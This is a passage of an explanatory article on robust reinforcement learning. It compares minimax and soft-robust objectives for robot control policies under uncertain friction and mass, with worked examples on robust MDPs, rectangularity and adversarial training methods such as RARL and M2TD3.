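# Minimax and soft-robust policy learning under uncertain environment parameters

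## Uncertain physical parameters and how a policy is scored across them

A control policy is a rule that turns what a machine senses into what it does next. Engineers often train policies in a physics simulator, where a robot's falls do little harm, and then copy the finished policy to the real machine. The simulator needs values for parameters such as friction, mass and joint damping, which nobody knows exactly. Minimax and soft-robust policy learning are two ways to account for this uncertainty during training. Minimax learning maximizes a policy's performance in the worst case the designer allows for, while soft-robust learning maximizes its average performance over the possible cases. The two methods can produce opposite behaviour from the same numbers, as in the example below of a robot on a floor that may be icy.

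### One robot, many simulators

Suppose a wheeled robot has to carry a load across a room. At each time step, it is in some state (position, heading, speed) and takes an action (a motor command). It then moves to the next state, partly by chance, and receives a reward, a number that is high for progress and low for a crash. The standard mathematical model of this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the possible states and actions, a reward for each transition, a distribution over starting states, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

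A policy, written π, gives an action (or a distribution over actions) for each situation. It may depend only on the current state, in which case it is stationary, or on the whole episode so far. The return is the total reward of one episode. Theorists usually discount it by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, for some γ below 1.

A simulator can play out this process only after someone has filled in the physics. Write w for one complete choice of the uncertain parameters, for example a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a load of 12 kg. Such a choice is a *setting*. Each setting gives a different MDP with the same states and actions, so the designer really has a family of MDPs indexed by w. The basic quantity is the expected return of a policy in one setting:

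J(π, w) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | policy π, setting w ]

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016), a method for training policies on many simulated models at once, sets up the problem this way for a simulated one-legged hopper. Here w can include torso mass, ground friction and joint damping. The policy does not receive w as an input, so it has to work across settings without that information.

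### Why the setting is uncertain

Parameters are uncertain partly because they are estimated from a finite number of trials. This applies to friction coefficients and also to transition probabilities in problems without any physics. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) criticized the common practice of estimating these probabilities from historical data and then computing the best policy as if the estimates were exact.

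Physical parameters change over time, so even a perfect measurement goes out of date. In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) note that robots degrade with use and that replacement parts can differ in weight from the originals. They also mention mass production, where one controller has to run thousands of manipulator arms that differ slightly because of manufacturing error. Parameters of the surroundings change too. Mopping a floor changes its friction, and a door left open in January lowers the room's temperature.

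A policy trained with the wrong value of a physical parameter can fail badly. In their 2016 experiments, Rajeswaran and colleagues used a standard method to train hopper policies, each on a single torso mass (3, 6 or 9 units), and then tested each policy over a range of masses. None of the three worked across the range. At masses only slightly different from the training value, the hopper tended to fall over when it tried to move forward. These experiments used one simulated body and one training algorithm from a decade ago, so they provide little evidence of how severe the problem is for a current robot. Six years later, though, Tanabe and colleagues still cited several studies in which policies performed significantly worse in reality than in the simulator.

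### Luck within an episode

Uncertainty about w is different from the randomness within an episode. The same robot can cross the same floor twice and get different returns because a wheel slips a little or a sensor reading is noisy. J(π, w) already averages over this randomness, and the mean return from a hundred crossings of a dry floor comes close to the expected return for dry floors. But repeated crossings don't average over w, because if the floor is icy today, all hundred happen on ice.

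Iyengar follows a convention from decision analysis, using "uncertainty" for random quantities whose probabilities are known and "ambiguity" for cases where the probabilities are unknown. A robot's wheel slip on a given floor is uncertainty in this sense. Which floor the robot will meet is also uncertainty if we know how often each floor occurs, and ambiguity if we don't.

Averaging a policy's score over settings does not distinguish low scores caused by the setting, such as a bad floor, from those caused by bad luck within an episode. Rajeswaran and colleagues write the average as a nested expectation, with an inner one over episodes in a given setting and an outer one over settings. They then merge the two into a single expectation over episodes, each with its own randomly drawn setting that stays fixed until the episode ends. This lets an ordinary training routine run almost unchanged,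 and training on randomly drawn settings is called domain randomization. They warn, however, that a policy with the best average may perform very unevenly from one setting to another.

### Static and time-varying uncertainty

The designer also has to specify when w may change. Under static uncertainty, w stays the same for the whole episode. Both examples that Tanabe and colleagues give are static, because the mass-produced arm has fixed dimensions and an ageing arm changes so slowly that it is effectively constant within an episode. Under time-varying uncertainty, w may change at every step, as it would for a robot that rolls off dry concrete onto a wet patch. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) credits the distinction to Iyengar and, independently, to Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition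 Matrices*. Both works present the problem as a game in which the designer commits to a policy and an adversary, often called "nature", then picks the transition probabilities that are worst for that policy, either once or again at each step.

The choice matters because a policy can learn about a static setting. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) give an example in which a decision maker chooses between the same two actions every second period. In one setting, the first action leads to a reward of 1 and the second to none, and in the other setting the rewards are swapped. The best stationary policy chooses at random with equal probability every time, so on average it gets the reward half the time in either setting. A policy with memory chooses at random only the first time, then uses the result to choose the rewarded action from then on. With a discount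 factor of 0.9, Grand-Clément's formulas give a worst-case return of about 2.37 for the stationary policy and 4.29 for the policy with memory.

If the adversary can switch settings between visits without seeing the coin, what the policy learned at the first visit doesn't help at the second. The optimal policy then tosses a coin at every visit, which guarantees 2.37. So the guarantee for the same two settings is quite different depending on whether the setting can change mid-episode.

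Choosing between static and time-varying dynamics involves a trade-off between statistics and computation. Nilim and El Ghaoui explain that static dynamics are much easier to estimate from data, but the resulting game appears hard to solve. The time-varying game can be solved efficiently, but it is difficult to choose a sensible range for dynamics that drift arbitrarily. As a compromise, they built the range as if the dynamics were static and then solved the time-varying game. This is conservative because the adversary can still choose to keep the setting constant, so the time-varying worst case can never be better than the static one.

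The worst-case return is sometimes the same whether the dynamics stay constant or change over time. Nilim and El Ghaoui find that, under rectangularity, the gap between the two cases vanishes as the horizon of a discounted problem grows. Rectangularity assumes that the worst dynamics can be chosen separately for each state, or for each state and action. A single friction coefficient does not fit this assumption well because it affects every state at once. Grand-Clément notes that for uncertainty sets without this property, changing dynamics can give a fixed policy a strictly lower return than any constant dynamics could.

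### Three scores

J(π, w) is one number per setting. To choose between policies, a designer has to boil these numbers down to one. Let U be the *uncertainty set*, all the settings the designer allows for; let w₀ be the *nominal setting*, the single best guess; and let p(w) be a probability distribution on settings. Then:

- Nominal score: J(π, w₀)
- Minimax score: the minimum of J(π, w) over all w in U
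- Soft-robust score: the sum of p(w) · J(π, w) over all w (an integral if w is continuous)

In each case, training maximizes the policy's score. Because returns are maximized, the second objective is strictly a max-min. The name "minimax" fits the convention Nilim and El Ghaoui use, in which the controller minimizes the largest expected cost.

A minimax score requires only the set of possible parameter values, while a soft-robust score also requires knowing how likely each one is, which is a demanding requirement. Nilim and El Ghaoui object to Bayesian approaches because they assume perfect knowledge of the whole prior distribution. Rajeswaran and colleagues instead treat the distribution as a subjective belief about the real machine and revise it as they collect data from that machine.

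The minimax approach still needs probabilities to decide which settings U includes. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann et al., 2010) uses an observed history of the process to construct a region that contains the unknown parameters with a pre-specified probability 1 − β, then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case performance over that region. In the true setting, the policy achieves at least its computed worst-case return with a probability no lower than the probability that the region contains the true parameters, a guarantee that Grand-Clément sets as an exercise. These probabilities describe how reliable the data are. Once U is fixed, the score does not distinguish between settings in the middle and settings at the edge.

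### The icy floor

Suppose the robot has three policies: cross the floor fast, at medium speed, or slowly. The floor is dry on 90 percent of days, damp on 9 percent and icy on 1 percent, and its condition does not change during a crossing. The expected returns are invented, but they follow a common pattern in which speed raises the return on a good surface and leads to a crash on ice.

| Policy | Dry (0.90) | Damp (0.09) | Icy (0.01) | Average | Worst |
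| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 100 | 60 | −500 | 90.4 | −500 |
| Medium | 85 | 80 | −20 | 83.5 | −20 |
| Slow | 40 | 40 | 30 | 39.9 | 30 |

The average for fast is 0.90 × 100 + 0.09 × 60 + 0.01 × (−500) = 90 + 5.4 − 5 = 90.4. This is the highest of the three averages, so the soft-robust objective selects fast. The nominal objective, with dry as the best guess, also selects fast. The worst-case returns are −500, −20 and 30, so the minimax objective selects slow.

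Neither fast nor slow is an obviously sensible choice. Fast does disastrously about one day in a hundred, while slow avoids this but scores 50.5 points less on average. Medium is not the best policy under either objective, but many designers would probably choose it because it scores only 6.9 points less than fast on average and 480 points more on ice. Intermediate objectives exist for cases like this, including conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages over only the worst fraction of cases.

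If the probability of ice rises from 0.01 to 0.03 and that of dry falls by the same amount, the average score of fast drops to 78.4 and that of medium only to 81.4, so the average now selects medium. An estimate based on one winter could easily be off by two days in a hundred. The minimax choice doesn't depend on these probabilities, but it does depend on which floors U includes. A designer who keeps only the floors that make up 99 percent of days drops ice from U. The worst cases are then 60, 80 and 40, so minimax also selects medium, which loses 20 points on ice.

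Suilen and colleagues would call the floor a multi-environment MDP, which is a finite set of MDPs that differ only in their transition probabilities, one of which applies from the start. They note that such a problem can be recast as one in which the robot's environment is a hidden part of the state. The three policies in the table ignore that possibility, since under none of them does the robot test the floor and then adjust its speed.

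### From transition tables to simulators

Both objectives predate the simulators. MDPs grew out of operations research in the late 1940s and 1950s, with inventory management as a common example, and researchers soon began to question their inputs. Silver (1963) studied this uncertainty in an MIT technical report, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, treated both a max-min version, solved as a game, and a Bayesian version. Grand-Clément considers this the first paper on robust MDPs. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, computed max-min strategies for probabilities known only through linear inequalities, which could encode statistical confidence limits or a verbal statement of likelihood.

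Control engineers had meanwhile developed robust control, a field with a similar aim: to design one controller that works for every plant in a stated set. The two lines of work met in the early 2000s. Iyengar faulted the earlier max-min work for not saying where the set of probabilities should come from, and for needing at least ten times the computation of the ordinary problem. Iyengar, like Nilim and El Ghaoui, built sets from statistical confidence regions and showed that the worst-case problem then takes only modestly more computation than the ordinary one. Nilim and El Ghaoui, whose work appeared in journal form as *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005), took from robust control the practice of solving the time-varying game as a bound on the static one.

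All of this assumed that a computer could go through the states one by one. That is impossible for a simulated running robot, whose state is continuous and has a dozen or more dimensions, and whose policy is a neural network. Rajeswaran and colleagues worked on such robots in 2016 and described their objective as a softer version of the max-min from robust control. Tanabe and colleagues returned to the strict max-min in 2022 and tested it on 19 simulated control tasks. Their uncertainty set contains only physical parameters that they can adjust in the simulator, so it is much simpler than a set of transition tables. But the worst setting is harder to find, because with neural networks there is no formula for it. It has to be searched for, and they regard that search as intractable in general.

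## How the minimax objective selects a policy

With three policies and three floors, you can find the minimax choice by reading down a column. But a robot with only 100 states and four actions per state has about 10^60 deterministic policies, too many to list. Dynamic programming, the standard method for ordinary MDPs, avoids listing them by finding the best action one state at a time. It also works for the minimax objective if the uncertainty set is rectangular. A single unknown friction coefficient does not give a rectangular set, and using dynamic programming anyway produces a policy more cautious than the physics requires.

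### The order of moves

A robust Markov decision process has the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary MDP, but a whole set U of possible transition probabilities. Theorists call one complete table of these probabilities a kernel. Each value of friction produces one kernel P, and the objective is

max over π of ( min over P in U of J(π, P) )

The designer chooses a policy, and the adversary then chooses the worst kernel for that policy. In the static version, the adversary knows the probabilities of any random choices in the policy but not their outcomes.

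Reversing the order can't hurt the designer, who would then see the kernel before choosing the best policy for it. When the order makes no difference, there is a pair (π\*, P\*) in which each is a best reply to the other, as in a Nash equilibrium. Grand-Clément proves that such a pair exists for rectangular sets that are closed and convex (a convex set contains every mixture of its members).

When it exists, the minimax policy is also optimal for one ordinary MDP, the one with kernel P\*. Minimax training then in effect replaces the best guess of the kernel with one particular pessimistic guess. In the icy-floor example, driving slowly is the best policy on ice, and that policy performs worst on ice, so the robot drives as if every day were icy.

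### One backup, with numbers

Let v(s) be the value of state s, meaning the best expected return from s onward. In an ordinary MDP, Bellman's equation sets v(s) equal to the expected reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The robust Bellman equation puts the adversary's minimum inside:

v(s) = max over a of ( min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ] )

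Here U(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions that the designer allows after action a in state s, and the sum is over next states s′. A backup evaluates the right-hand side at one state, using the current estimates of v.

Suppose the robot is halfway across the room and can go fast or slowly. Either action can take it to the other side, a state with a value of 100, or make it crash, a state with a value of −200. Going slowly lowers the reward by 20 because it takes longer, and the discount factor is 0.9. All the numbers are invented.

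| Action | Reward | Crash probability, best guess | Crash probability, highest allowed | Ordinary backup | Robust backup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 76.5 | 49.5 |
| Slow | −20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 67.3 | 64.6 |

The adversary moves as much probability as it can onto the next state with the lowest value, here the crash. For fast this gives 0.9 × (0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 200) = 49.5, and for slow −20 + 0.9 × (0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 200) = 64.6. The robust backup therefore selects slow and sets the value of the state to 64.6, while the ordinary backup selects fast. The robust choice depends on the upper limit of the crash probability for fast, not on the best guess, and it switches from fast to slow when that limit exceeds about 9.4 percent.

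Value iteration applies the backup to every state in repeated sweeps. Each sweep multiplies the largest error in v by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 it takes at most 44 sweeps to reduce the error to 1 percent of its initial size. The designer then chooses the best action in each state according to v. Grand-Clément shows that if v is off by at most ε, the resulting policy's value is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the best policy's, which is 18ε at this discount factor.

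Minimax sometimes favours the fast option. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zou, 2022) uses an uncertainty set called R-contamination, in which an adversary can, with probability R, send the system to any state. The worst-case value of the next state is then (1 − R) times its nominal average plus R times the lowest value of any state. With R = 0.1 and a crash as the lowest-valued state, the backup gives about 50.9 for fast and 40.6 for slow. Fast scores higher because the adversary can crash a slow robot as easily as a fast one, so slowing down gives up 20 and adds almost no protection.

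The term for the lowest value is the same for every state and action, so it never affects which action is best. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, the rest is the ordinary Bellman equation with a discount factor of γ(1 − R), here 0.81, so the robust policy is the optimal policy for the nominal model with that lower discount factor. Wang and Zou recommend the uncertainty set for systems that suffer random perturbations, adversarial attacks or outliers in the data. It would be a poor choice for a robot that might meet ice, because the danger there depends on what the robot does.

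### Rectangularity

In the backup above, the adversary picked a crash probability for one action in one state and ignored every other state. This is valid only if U contains every combination of such local choices, just as a rectangle in the plane contains every pairing of an allowed x with an allowed y.

In a *state-action rectangular* set, the adversary chooses transition probabilities separately for each pair of state and action. In a *state rectangular* set, it chooses them separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in that state may depend on one another. The set U is state rectangular if combining any two of its kernels, using one kernel's probabilities in some states and the other's in the rest, always gives a kernel in U.

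Dynamic programming works for an ordinary MDP because the action in one state does not restrict the action in another, so the best choices in each state can be combined into one policy. Rectangularity likewise lets the adversary choose the transition probabilities in each state independently. For a fixed stationary policy, finding the worst kernel then becomes an ordinary MDP in which the adversary's actions are the transition probabilities allowed in each state and the rewards are negated. The worst choices in each state together form a kernel in U, so the backups converge to a worst-case value that a kernel in U attains.

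Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, credit Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, with the main result for state-action rectangular sets, that some optimal policy is always deterministic and stationary. They list Wiesemann and colleagues among those who extended much of the theory to state rectangular sets. If these sets are closed and convex, an optimal stationary policy still exists, but it may have to randomize, so the maximum in the Bellman equation is taken over probability distributions on actions.

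Minimax policies sometimes need to randomize. If exactly one of two actions works and the adversary decides which, a coin toss between them succeeds half the time, whereas a deterministic policy always fails. A state-action rectangular adversary can disable both actions, so that no policy earns anything, even though the designer never considered a world in which both fail. State rectangular sets can rule this out. In the sets that Ho and colleagues study, the adversary has a fixed budget in each state for deviating from the nominal probabilities and must divide it among the actions. They report that such sets typically lead to better-performing policies, for example when the designer estimates the set from data.

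### One floor, one friction

A shared friction coefficient violates both kinds of rectangularity. Grand-Clément illustrates the consequences with an abstract example that has a single unknown number p between 0 and 1, which can be interpreted as the grip of a floor.

Suppose the robot starts beside a crate or at the foot of a ramp, with equal probability, and only its first action counts. Sliding the crate earns 1 − p on average, because grip hinders sliding, while leaving it in place loses 1. Climbing the ramp earns 2p − 1 on average, which is negative on a slippery floor, and staying at the foot earns 0.

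If the same p applies in both places, the best minimax policy always slides the crate and climbs the ramp half the time. Its expected return is

½(1 − p) + ½ · ½(2p − 1) = ¼

for every value of p. What the robot loses at the crate on a grippy floor it makes up on the ramp.

A rectangular adversary can choose full grip at the crate and no grip at the ramp, although no single value of p produces that combination. Against this choice, sliding earns 0 and climbing would lose 1, so the minimax policy never climbs and guarantees 0. On floors with a single value of p, it earns ½(1 − p), which falls to 0 at full grip. The policy that sometimes climbs guarantees ¼ on these floors, and the robot gives up that guarantee to protect itself from a floor that cannot exist. On slippery floors (p below ½), however, the minimax policy earns more than the policy that sometimes climbs.

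The rectangular solution makes more sense if friction varies over time. Grand-Clément considers an adversary that may change the kernel at every step, after seeing the current state. Against this adversary, the worst-case return of any stationary policy equals its static worst case over the smallest state-rectangular set that contains U. If the adversary also sees the action, the same holds for the smallest state-action-rectangular set. A robot that crosses patches of ice, carpet and wet concrete is therefore closer to the rectangular model than one that stays on a uniform floor, although real patches aren't arranged to minimize the robot's return.

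A designer with a uniform floor could require one friction value shared across all states, but then the robust Bellman equation would not give the correct value. The backups still converge, but each one minimizes separately in its own state, so they compute the value for the enlarged, rectangular set. That value is a valid lower bound for the real floors, but it is unnecessarily low.

Grand-Clément shows that, for a closed and convex uncertainty set, the robust Bellman equation gives the correct minimax value for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set is state rectangular. The equation may still give the correct value for a particular robot with particular rewards when the set is not state rectangular, because the proof depends on allowing every reward function.

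Sharing one parameter across states also makes the best policy depend on where the robot starts. If it always starts at the ramp, it should never climb, because it has no crate to offset a slippery floor. If it starts at either place with equal probability, it should climb half the time. If the uncertainty set is instead closed, convex and state-rectangular, one stationary policy is optimal from every starting distribution.

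### Evaluating the worst case can be NP-hard

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general algorithm. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that builds on the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether some round trip through a network of points and one-way links visits every point exactly once.

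In the proof, the points are states and the policy has no choices to make. The policy earns 1 at its home state and nothing elsewhere, so the adversary tries to keep it away from home. The uncertainty set contains the kernels that use only the given links and in which the probabilities of entering each state, like those of leaving it, add up to 1. The condition on incoming probabilities couples the transitions from different states, so the set is not rectangular. With n states, the average time between visits home is at most n steps. Discounting makes irregular gaps worth more to the policy than regular ones with the same average, so the adversary does best if every gap lasts exactly n steps. This is possible only if the robot can make a round trip through every state, in which case the worst-case return is 1/(1 − γⁿ). Determining whether the worst-case return is that low therefore also determines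 whether such a round trip exists.

This result concerns general convex sets, and the set used in the proof does not resemble a set of friction values. If friction is the only unknown parameter, an engineer can evaluate a policy at 100 friction values and take the lowest return. This becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows, since a dozen parameters with ten values each give 10¹² combinations. It also doesn't show how to find the best policy.

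### When the policy needs memory

In general, the best minimax policy may also need to remember what has happened. In the earlier example, where the rewards of two actions may be swapped and one of the two kernels applies throughout, memory nearly doubles the guaranteed return.

A stationary policy can do no better than a fair coin toss at every visit. Rewards arrive at times 1, 3, 5 and so on, so the guarantee is

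½(γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …) = ½ · γ/(1 − γ²) = 0.45/0.19 ≈ 2.37

at a discount factor of 0.9. With memory, only the first reward depends on a coin toss:

γ · ( ½ + γ²/(1 − γ²) ) ≈ 0.9 × (0.5 + 4.263) ≈ 4.29

A decision maker who knew the right action from the start would earn about 4.74, so not knowing it reduces the return by only half of the first reward. A policy that always starts with the same action instead of flipping a coin still guarantees 3.84, because one failure is enough to identify the kernel.

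This uncertainty set is state rectangular because the uncertainty affects only one state. Memory helps here because the set is not convex. It contains two kernels but none of the mixtures between them. If the adversary can instead choose any fixed p between 0 and 1, where one action works with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, it can pick p = ½. Every attempt is then a fair coin toss, so there is nothing to learn, and the guarantee drops to 2.37 with or without memory.

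| What the adversary may do | Best guarantee without memory | Best guarantee with memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick one of the two kernels, once | 2.37 | 4.29 |
| Pick any p from 0 to 1, once | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Switch between the two kernels at every visit | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Choose the outcome of each action separately | 0 | 0 |

The policy with memory is also fragile because it never checks again after the first visit. If the kernel then switches once and stays switched, the policy picks the wrong action forever and earns only 0.45, while the coin-tossing policy still earns 2.37.

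The first row is the closest match for a robot on a uniform floor, because friction is fixed during the crossing and an equal mixture of the kernels for ice and dry concrete generally isn't the kernel of any floor. The robot can learn about the friction from wheel slip, but a stationary minimax policy can't use that information. This is the main argument for policies that identify the setting as they run.

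### Coupled sets and the cost of an exact answer

Mannor, Mebel and Xu responded to the criticism of over-caution with coupled uncertainty sets, which limit how the adversary can combine local choices. Ho and colleagues describe these "k-rectangular" sets as allowing the transition probabilities of different states to depend on one another. They also mention factor models by Goyal and Grand-Clément, in which all the transition probabilities depend on a few underlying factors, as a robot's depend on friction and mass. In the example of the crate and the ramp, fully coupling the two states raises the guarantee from 0 to ¼.

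Grand-Clément counts k-rectangular sets among three families of non-rectangular sets that remain tractable under additional assumptions. Rectangularity is necessary when the Bellman equation must hold for every possible reward function, and these assumptions avoid that requirement by restricting the problem. For instance, several non-rectangular models remain tractable when the reward does not depend on the next state. The designer has to check case by case whether a robot's task meets such assumptions.

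Computation is now much less of an obstacle for rectangular sets. Ho and colleagues speed up the backup for state rectangular sets by reducing it to a small number of projection problems, each of which involves finding the point closest to the nominal probabilities that satisfies a constraint. Their method is several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP. The extra computation that state rectangular sets require is therefore a weak reason to prefer state-action rectangular sets, which give the adversary more freedom.

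The amount of computation needed for an exact answer depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) study state-action rectangular sets with a constant discount factor in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*. Each set contains the distributions within some distance of the nominal one. If the distance is the total deviation over all next states (L₁) or the largest single deviation (L∞), their algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the inputs have. The result for L₁ is new, and the one for L∞ improves on an earlier bound.

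For Euclidean distance, and for L_p distances with any larger whole number p, Asadi and colleagues prove that solving the problem exactly is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of p-th roots of whole numbers reaches a given threshold. For square roots, this has been an open problem since 1976, with no known polynomial-time algorithm. The optimal policy itself can also involve roots. Grand-Clément gives a problem with two states, two actions, rewards of 0 or 1 and a discount factor of ½ in which the best policy picks one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

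Engineers can mostly ignore this hardness result because value iteration approximates the answer closely enough for their purposes. A more serious limit is that all these algorithms store a value for every state, which is impossible for a walking robot with continuous joint angles. Training a neural network against the worst setting found by a search avoids this problem, but there is no longer a proof that no other setting is worse.

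### What a minimax guarantee promises

Let z be the minimax value and π\* a policy that attains it. If the real kernel belongs to U and stays fixed, the expected return of π\* from the stated starting distribution is at least z. No other policy has a higher minimum expected return over U.

The worst-case guarantee holds only if the real kernel is in U. When ice was left out of U in the icy-floor example, the minimax objective selected the medium policy, with a computed worst case of 80, but the robot scored −20 on an icy day. The theory does not describe how quickly performance falls outside the set. A statistical confidence region makes it likely that U contains the real kernel, but only if the data come from the conditions the robot will face.

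The guarantee also applies only to the expected return, which averages over the randomness within an episode. In the backup example, the slow action's worst-case value of 64.6 includes a 2 percent chance of a crash worth −200. Over many crossings in the worst allowed setting, the mean return would settle at 64.6 or higher, but any single crossing can still end in a crash. A designer who wants to limit single crashes has to include that limit in the reward or the objective.

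The theorems also assume that the rewards are known and that the policy has access to the true state. A robot that estimates its position from noisy sensors doesn't meet the second condition, so its simulated worst case needs a separate argument. The uncertainty set determines whether the guarantee still holds when the kernel changes during an episode. If the set is state-action rectangular, or convex and state rectangular, a stationary minimax policy keeps its guaranteed minimum return even if the kernel changes at every step. The return of the two-kernel policy with memory falls below its guarantee under such changes, from 4.29 to 0.45.

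If the minimization algorithm misses the worst kernel, the value it reports for z is too high, which makes the policy's worst case look better than it is. The designer can bound this error for a rectangular set with a table of states, but when an algorithm only searches a set of physical parameters, the reported worst case is just the worst one it has found so far.

Even an exact minimum gives little information about a policy's return elsewhere in U. Two policies with the same worst-case return tie under the objective, however much their returns differ in ordinary settings. In the extreme case, if U contains a setting in which every policy fails equally badly, all policies tie.

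## Algorithms that search for the worst setting

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network policy on simulated experience. For the minimax objective, it replaces the exact minimum with a search that runs during training. The search can settle on a setting that is not the worst one. It can also make training so unstable that the policy's worst-case return ends up lower than with plain domain randomization.

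### Chasing a moving minimum

Ordinary training estimates the gradient of the expected return J(π, w), which is the direction of change in the policy's weights that raises the return fastest, and takes a small step in that direction. Minimax training needs this gradient in the worst setting for the current policy. That setting can change after any step, because a policy that improves on ice may get worse on rubber.

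Checking a grid of settings after every policy update would take too much simulation. With three uncertain parameters, ten values of each and 30 episodes per combination, one check takes 30,000 episodes, or up to 30 million time steps if an episode can last 1,000. Tanabe and colleagues use such a grid to test finished policies, but their training run for a three-parameter task lasts only 5 million time steps. Algorithms therefore keep an estimate of the worst case and improve it gradually as they train the policy. The estimate may be a particular setting or a second neural network that disturbs the robot.

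### Forces in place of friction

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained a second network to push the robot instead of varying friction or mass during training. They considered it infeasible to list every parameter that a simulator might get wrong, and argued that forces can represent these errors. High friction, for example, acts like an extra force at the contact point, opposing motion.

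The second network is the adversary. It observes the same state as the policy and applies forces at points that the designer has chosen, such as both feet of a two-legged walker or the centre of a pendulum. Its reward at each step is the negative of the robot's. Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and improve the policy for a set number of iterations.
2. Hold the policy fixed and improve the adversary for a set number of iterations.
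3. Repeat.

The adversary has to keep learning, or the policy could overfit to one fixed pattern of pushes. The forces it learns make physical sense. When a cart is still and its pole is already leaning, the adversary pushes the pole further over. When a one-legged hopper is on the ground, the adversary counteracts gravity and reduces friction.

Unlike a friction coefficient, the force RARL learns reacts to the robot's state and can change at every step. RARL therefore trains for time-varying disturbances, including some that no constant friction could produce. It may also miss errors that matter. For example, a heavier torso changes the forces throughout the body, and pushes on the feet can only roughly imitate that.

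To test RARL, Pinto and colleagues trained policies with the simulator's standard mass and friction, then changed these values. The baseline was the same training algorithm without an adversary. When the friction differed from the training value, the baseline's return fell significantly, while RARL's fell less. When they varied torso mass and friction together, for the hopper and for a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, RARL had a higher return at most combinations. These tests show that training with pushes beats training in a single fixed simulator, but not whether it beats randomizing the mass and friction, which is simpler.

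RARL did less well when Tanabe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 on RARL's original five tasks, using TD3, a newer training algorithm that reuses stored experience. They froze each finished policy, trained fresh adversaries against it and recorded the lowest return. RARL policies scored higher than policies trained by TD3 with no adversary on the hopper (820 against 500) and marginally higher on the pendulum, but lower on the other three tasks, including the two-legged walker (3,110 against 3,740). RARL with its original training algorithm did worse still, scoring 140 on the walker.

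### When taking turns diverges

Tanabe and colleagues attribute much of RARL's trouble to the alternation itself. They illustrate this with a game in which the policy is a single number x, the adversary is a single number y, and the return is

J(x, y) = y² − x² + αxy

The policy chooses x to maximize J, the adversary chooses y to minimize it, and α sets how strongly x and y interact. The best x for a given y is (α/2)y, and the worst y for a given x is −(α/2)x, so the solution is x = y = 0.

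Suppose α = 3, y starts at 1, and the two players take turns jumping to their best replies. Then x becomes 1.5, y becomes −2.25, x becomes −3.375 and y becomes about 5.06. Each round multiplies the distance from the solution by 2.25. The players move away from the solution whenever α is greater than 2, even though the game is well behaved, with a single peak in x and a single valley in y.

The same game converges if both players take small steps along their gradients at the same time. With α = 3 and a step size of 0.1, each step reduces the distance from the solution by about 15 percent, so about a fifth of it remains after ten steps. With a step size above about 0.31, the simultaneous version diverges too.

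The example exaggerates RARL's problem, because RARL stops each phase after a set number of iterations instead of finding the best reply. Tanabe and colleagues accept that stopping early helps, but they point to a second source of instability. Many algorithms train the policy with a critic, a network that estimates the return from a given state and action. RARL's critic does not take the disturbance as an input. As the adversary changes, the same state and action lead to different returns, so the critic must keep relearning its estimates.

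### M2TD3 step by step

M2TD3, the algorithm that Tanabe and colleagues propose, gives the critic this missing input. It searches directly over physical parameters, which stay fixed during each episode. The name stands for max-min TD3, and the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a setting for the episode. Run the policy in it, with some random noise added to the actions, and store every transition together with the setting.
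2. Train the critic on a random batch of 100 stored transitions.
3. On every second time step, use the critic to score five candidate worst settings. A candidate's score is the average estimated return of the policy's actions in that setting, over a batch of stored states.
4. Take the candidate with the lowest score. Adjust the policy's weights to raise that score, and at the same time move the candidate in the direction that lowers it.
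5. Replace a candidate with a random setting if it is too close to another candidate, or if it accounts for no more than 5 percent of recent lowest scores.

In step 2, the critic Q learns to satisfy

Q(s, a, w) ≈ r + γ Q(s′, π(s′), w)

where s′ is the next state and w is the same setting on both sides. Because Q is a smooth function of w, the algorithm can compute how the estimated return would change if friction rose slightly, without running the simulator again. The policy π does not receive w, so nobody has to know the friction when the robot is in use.

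In step 1, the algorithm draws settings uniformly from the uncertainty set for the first 100,000 time steps, which trains the critic on the whole set. It then draws them near the candidates, favouring those with the lowest recent scores, and gradually narrows the range around each one. This supplies more of the states that a robot reaches in bad settings, such as skids on ice, which the score in step 3 would otherwise underrepresent. However, narrow sampling gives the critic less data from the rest of the set, which makes its estimates there less reliable, so a candidate can miss a dangerous setting that the algorithm has rarely sampled.

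### Adversaries stuck at a local minimum

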